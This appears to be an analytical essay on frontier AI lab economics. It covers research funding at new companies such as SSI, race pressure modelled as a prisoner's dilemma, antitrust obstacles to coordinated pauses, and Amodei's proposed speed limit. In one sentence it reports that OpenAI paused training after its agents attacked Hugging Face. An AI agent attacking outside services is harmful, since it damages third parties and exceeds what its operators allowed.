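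Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion and its staff at just over 50, or more than $100 million per employee. Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee, although much of that compute serves customers. A researcher at SSI may therefore have less trouble getting chips than one at a much larger lab, at least while SSI's funding lasts.

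SSI's time horizon seems to have shortened. In late August 2026, Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said the company would launch its first language model within about a week. Globes also reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. SSI has gone two years without a product, which is a long time in this industry but short compared with the decades that Bell Labs could wait.

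A product may also come from long-horizon research. Outside experts told Globes that SSI's model could apparently update its own weights while reading a document. If so, SSI had made progress on continual learning, the problem Jerry Tworek could not get enough chips to work on at OpenAI. The experts were guessing about a secretive company, so this is weak evidence that SSI succeeded. It does suggest that one company can take up a question that has lost support at another.

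Yann LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. LeCun is pursuing the same research question he had at Meta, but the company is too young to show whether its investors will remain patient. The $1 billion would pay for about nine days of Anthropic's compute. That could be enough if LeCun is right that progress requires a different method, but it would not last long if his method also needs enormous training runs.

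Other departures have added less variety. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop is trying to automate research, which several frontier labs are already doing. Some researchers also return to frontier labs, as Luke Metz and Lilian Weng did when they left Thinking Machines for OpenAI.

When researchers leave a lab to continue their work elsewhere, usually only part of the research moves with them. They take their knowledge, but the old employer keeps the code, the data and the unpublished results. If only half of a team leaves, the new company has to hire the other half of its team and repeat some experiments. This delays the work, but the delay may be worth accepting if the old employer was about to cancel it.

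Investors will fund this kind of company because its long-term research could produce a very valuable model. They have much less reason to fund a theory of how goal-directed agents behave or a study of the harm that existing chatbots do. Separate companies therefore protect unusual ways of building AI better than they protect safety research that can't be sold.

### Why a lab may want a limit it will not adopt alone

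In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures by the day after publication. According to another count he quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

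The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They included Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who help decide what OpenAI researches, so this is good evidence that race pressure influences the people who allocate research. But the belief is also convenient for executives, because it makes others responsible for the race.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two labs each decide whether to wait a few months before training a more powerful model. The table gives the value of each outcome to one lab, including its share of the risk of a disaster.

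| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 10 | 2 |
| Lab goes ahead | 12 | 6 |

The lab is better off going ahead whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both go ahead and get 6, although each would get 10 if both waited.

A penalty can change this. If the penalty for going ahead is 3, a lab that goes ahead while its rival waits gets only 9, so it prefers to wait too. But if it expects its rival to go ahead, it still does better by going ahead itself, because it gets 3 instead of 2. The lab therefore has to be able to check what its rival is doing. With a penalty of 5, the lab does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so the labs need to trust only the authority that imposes the penalty.

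*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected in September that labs do not need the government's permission to slow down. He is right that they can do something alone. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz argues that labs would even benefit from moving more resources to safety, because they invest far too little in it now. If so, the table overstates how much a lab would lose by acting alone, at least for modest changes.

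The table is more realistic for long delays. Anthropic said it would support a pause only if other labs stopped too, arguing that if it stopped alone, another lab would take the lead.

Labs also have a legal reason to want a government to impose the limit. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that an agreement to stop developing models could closely resemble one. A lab that pauses on its own takes little legal risk, but the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a formal agreement between labs credible also help prove that it exists.

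Felstead considers a compromise in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and decides when development must stop. This would be easier to defend in court, but one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work. Arguing that the pause is for safety might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence when an engineers' association claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A law requiring the pause would largely solve the problem, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

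The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for the labs to coordinate their pacing anyway, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September. Their support would not protect the labs from a federal antitrust case.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

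Dario Amodei published more detailed proposals at the end of November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggests giving the government the power to block training or releases. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

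Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can sustain alone.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep smaller ones out. His main argument is that fixed costs burden small companies more. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay the equivalent of 0.05% of its annual compute bill, while a start-up that spends $100 million a year would spend a fifth of its budget on them. Sacks also said such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

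A law could answer much of this objection by exempting companies that use little compute. But safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The exemption also might not cover companies like SSI, which has few employees but expects to use a lot of compute. A badly designed law could therefore burden some companies that are trying something different.

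Regulatory capture explains the audits better than it explains the speed limit. Audits are cheap for a large lab, but the speed limit would most restrict the labs whose models are best at building their successors, so a company that only wanted to keep out start-ups would have little reason to propose it. Amodei may sincerely fear an accident, and Anthropic may also gain from some of the rules.

The labs also disagree about what to limit. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, while Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's own proposals outside Anthropic. The Trump administration has a more basic objection. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes the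 Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Would slower releases free resources?

While a lab waits to train its next model, it can use its chips to serve customers, test ideas for improving that model, or do safety research. Serving customers brings in money immediately, and the experiments help the lab when the race resumes, so safety researchers may get very little of the extra compute unless a share is reserved for them.

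The effect also depends on what the lab delays. If it holds back a release but lets its own researchers use the model, customers wait while the lab keeps racing internally. Amodei's speed limit applies to internal use, so it would slow development more directly. If the law let safety researchers use the new model during the wait, they would have better AI agents than their colleagues for two or three months, which would shift research labour towards safety even if nobody changed jobs.

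A common limit could help long-horizon research by making rivals release new models less often. In the earlier example, a quick project is worth 30 after one year and a long project is worth 100 after four. If rivals release three generations of models a year, and each has about a 16% chance of making the lab's project worthless, the yearly risk is 40% and the lab should choose the quick project. With two generations a year, the risk falls to about 29%. The lab should then choose the long project, because its expected value is 26, compared with 21 for the quick one.

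Protecting research from the race requires a substantial slowdown. If a new generation of models normally takes four months, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce the number of generations from three a year to about two, but only if development stopped completely during the wait. Researchers could keep working with older models, so the real effect would be smaller. A lab that expected the waiting periods to end soon would also have little reason to start a four-year project.

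Mandatory risk assessments would create more safety work, mostly testing models and writing reports before each deadline. Labs might take people away from research on more distant problems to do it. A slower race would give researchers more time, which Gan's model suggests could reduce the risk of a catastrophe much more than extra compute would. Their managers would still decide whether they could spend that time on long-horizon safety research.

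### Publicly funded research

Governments can pay for work that neither labs nor investors want, as they do with long cancer trials. Public researchers may also be less hurried, as was the case for the structural genomics groups.

Compute is the main limit on public research. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year. Public researchers can use a machine like Isambard-AI for many experiments on smaller models, but they cannot repeat a frontier lab's largest experiments.

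Researchers outside the labs also need access to what they study. Anyone can examine the weights of a downloadable model, so interpretability research is possible at a university. But outside researchers need a lab's permission to study its best unreleased model or its records of how people use a chatbot. Embedded evaluators will have some of this access, and a law could extend it to academics studying questions that take longer to answer. Labs would probably resist giving access to researchers who intended to publish everything they learned.

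Public money is most useful for subjects that need few chips and no secrets, such as agent foundations. A few dozen theorists cost very little by the standards of a frontier lab. They would need contracts long enough to solve their problems, but a government worried about falling behind another country may, like the labs, prefer research that produces results soon.
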